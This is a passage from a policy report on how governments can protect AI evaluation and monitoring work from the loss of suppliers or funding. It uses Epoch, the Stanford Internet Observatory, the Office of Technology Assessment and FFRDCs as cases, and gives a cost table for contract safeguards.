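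Some people in AI safety also objected to the new company's purpose. They had supported Epoch because they thought better public information would help society prepare for advanced AI, and the founders were now using their expertise to speed up automation. The complaint came three months after Besiroglu apologised for how Epoch handled OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath. For a government, the practical worry is that someone who has helped officials understand the industry may soon be selling to that industry.

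A contract can name key staff and require the supplier to tell the client before replacing them, but it can't stop people resigning. A government that only reads published data lacks even that protection. Epoch hired to replace the lost capacity, and donors continued to support it. The departures set Epoch back but didn't interrupt supply, partly because its methods and data were already public.

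### Pressure on the Stanford Internet Observatory

Political opponents can make monitoring too costly for an outside body to continue. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group founded in 2019, studied the abuse of online platforms. Before the 2020 US election it helped lead a partnership that tracked false claims about voting. Election officials could report these claims to the partnership, which analysed them and alerted the platforms.

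Republicans accused the partnership of helping the government censor conservatives. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Stanford's records in 2023, and activists sued the university and the researchers. The technology newsletter Platformer reported in June 2024 that Stanford had spent millions of dollars on legal costs and was winding the group down. Its founding director, Alex Stamos, had already stepped down, and the university had not renewed the contract of its research manager, Renée DiResta.

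Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory. It said that child safety work would continue under new leadership, and that it was looking for money because the founding grants would soon run out. Legal pressure was therefore not the only cause, though Stanford also said it was worried that lawsuits and congressional investigations were discouraging research. Later that month the Supreme Court rejected a related lawsuit against the federal government because the plaintiffs lacked standing, but most of the observatory's leaders had already left.

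After the election partnership ended, the University of Washington, one of its members, continued to study election rumours, so some of the expertise remained available. But officials no longer had the same central place to send reports.

The observatory also did work that would count as AI monitoring. In December 2023, its researcher David Thiel reported more than 3,000 suspected images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public collection used to train image generators. The collection's owners took it offline and released a cleaned version the following year. No government had commissioned the study, and nobody was obliged to repeat it if the observatory stopped.

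AI evaluators could face similar pressure if a finding embarrassed a government or a large company. A nonprofit with twenty staff would struggle to pay legal bills that a rich university found burdensome. A government client can agree to cover the cost of defending work it commissioned, though a later administration may itself apply the pressure.

### The loss of the Office of Technology Assessment

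A public team can disappear too, as the Office of Technology Assessment did. Congress created it in 1972 to give members neutral advice on science and technology, and a board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans oversaw it. Its staff worked with panels of outside experts and produced about 750 reports. In 1983, it found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and five years later Congress banned most private employers from using them for that purpose.

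The new Republican majority cut off the office's funding in 1995. Critics thought it was too slow and duplicated others' work, and some suspected it of Democratic bias. It had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million, more than twice the American AI testing centre's current allocation, even before adjusting for inflation. The law that created the office is still in force, but it did not keep the office open without funding.

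Congress kept the reports, but the staff dispersed and took their working methods with them. GAO began a trial of technology assessments in 2002 but didn't set up a dedicated science and technology team until 2019. Congress could also turn to its own research service and the National Academies, but neither had quite the same role. By contrast, NIST had a fully trained team of vulnerability analysts again within nine months.

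That comparison is not entirely fair, because NIST wanted its analysts back while Congress had chosen to close its office. But it shows that in-house work protects a government from a supplier's decisions, not from its own. A hostile legislature can end either kind of monitoring, though an outside body may be harder to close if it has other clients and donors.

### What each safeguard costs

Governments can reduce these risks before a partner leaves. The table estimates the cost of four safeguards for an invented six-month contract, worth £400,000, for a private hacking test. It uses the earlier estimate of £16,700 a month for a researcher at the British institute. The amounts of extra work are assumptions, so the costs are only a guide.

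| Safeguard | Extra work | Cost | Share of contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government owns the code and data, and installs them itself | Two staff-months | £33,400 | 8% |
| A second supplier builds a fifth of the tasks | £80,000 of work and one staff-month | £96,700 | 24% |
| An official works full-time in the contractor's team | Six staff-months | £100,200 | 25% |
| Officials rerun a sample of the test | One staff-month and about £1,500 of computing | £18,200 | 5% |

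Using all four would add more than 60% to the price, so most contracts would justify only some of them, and a one-off literature review may need none.

**Ownership of code and data** has to cover the tasks, the scoring software, the full records of each attempt and any results from human participants, as well as the final report. The government should receive the code and data at intervals, because a supplier in trouble may be unable or unwilling to hand over anything at the end. Officials should also install the test on their own computers before they make the last payment, since a package that has only run on the contractor's machines often depends on something nobody listed.

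A supplier may charge more if it can't reuse its work, and it will usually keep the rights to tools it built before the contract. The government can accept a permanent licence for those tools instead of buying them. This safeguard would have preserved most of what mattered at Papers with Code, but it would not have helped NIST's vulnerability database, which lacked analysts.

A second supplier keeps another group in practice and weakens the first one's bargaining position, but the agency also has to use the second group's work. CISA began adding its own details to vulnerability entries in May 2024, three months after NIST's contract lapsed. The inspector general found that CISA did nearly all the same tasks, but NIST did not make proper use of CISA's data until a change in March 2025. NIST's system could not show which agency had supplied a detail, and NIST did not want CISA's work to look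 like its own.

The inspector general estimated that the overlap had wasted about $200,000 since May 2024. If the two systems had been compatible from the start, that would have been a small price for backing up a database that about 300,000 people use in a month. Two AI evaluators should therefore use the same task format, such as Inspect's, and occasionally run each other's tests.

**Placing staff with the contractor** is the best way to learn what nobody writes down. An official who helps build a test will know why the team dropped some tasks and which results looked suspicious. The official also does useful work, so the table overstates the extra cost. The risks are that the official becomes too friendly with the contractor's team to criticize its work well, or that the contractor offers the official a job. Barring officials from accepting such a job for a year would reduce the second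 risk, and rotating them would reduce both.

**In-house reruns** check the contractor's work and let officials practice running the test without the contractor. If officials can take the stored package, repeat a fifth of the attempts and get similar scores, they could keep the test going for a while if the contractor left. This is probably the best value of the four, and it helps the government remain an informed buyer. But it doesn't show that officials could write harder tasks when the old ones become too easy for new models, which may happen within months for hacking tests.

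**Multi-year funding** lets a supplier hire permanent staff and gives officials time to plan a replacement. The three-year EU lots and the four-year award to the National Physical Laboratory have this advantage over Britain's first contracts. Longer commitments are less flexible, though, and a government may end up paying for tests of a danger that no longer seems important. It can limit the loss with a yearly review and an agreed fee for ending early.

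Optional extensions give much weaker protection. They let the government continue a contract but don't oblige it to, so the supplier can't count on the money. CISA already had an option for the vulnerability catalogue and used it only hours before the deadline. The American testing centre's agreement with SecureBio has the same weakness, because four of its years are optional. Setting a fixed date for each renewal decision, say six months ahead, would cost almost nothing. Paying the old and new suppliers to overlap for two or three months would cost more, but it would let the new staff train before the old ones leave.

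### Federally funded research centres

Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) combine several of these safeguards. US rules have long allowed an agency to sponsor an FFRDC for work that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can do as effectively. The FFRDC may see sensitive government data and companies' secrets. In exchange, it must avoid conflicts of interest, open its affairs to the sponsor and not use its privileged position to compete with private firms.

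A sponsoring agreement can last up to five years, and the agency must review the need for the centre before renewing the agreement. It must also explain how the two sides would end their relationship in an orderly way, including what would happen to the assets. Few ordinary testing contracts seem to include such careful plans for an ending.

This structure works best when the government owns the premises and equipment. The University of California ran the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1943 until 2006, when a consortium that included the university took over. Another consortium replaced it in 2018. The laboratory and most of its employees stayed both times. Britain had a similar arrangement at the National Physical Laboratory, which the company Serco managed from 1995 until the government took back control at the start of 2015.

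At other centres, the staff and much of the equipment belong to the parent organisation, so replacing that organisation is harder. The rules also make a centre expensive to set up, and they weaken competition because the sponsor usually renews the agreement without seeking rival bids. Congress has long capped how much work the defence department can buy from its centres, partly because of complaints about their cost and growth.

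The status also does not guarantee that funding arrives on time. MITRE runs the vulnerability catalogue through the centre it operates for the Department of Homeland Security, and the work still came within hours of stopping. A centre for AI evaluation would give its staff a stable place to work and have strict rules on conflicts of interest, but an official would still need to renew each project's funding before the deadline.
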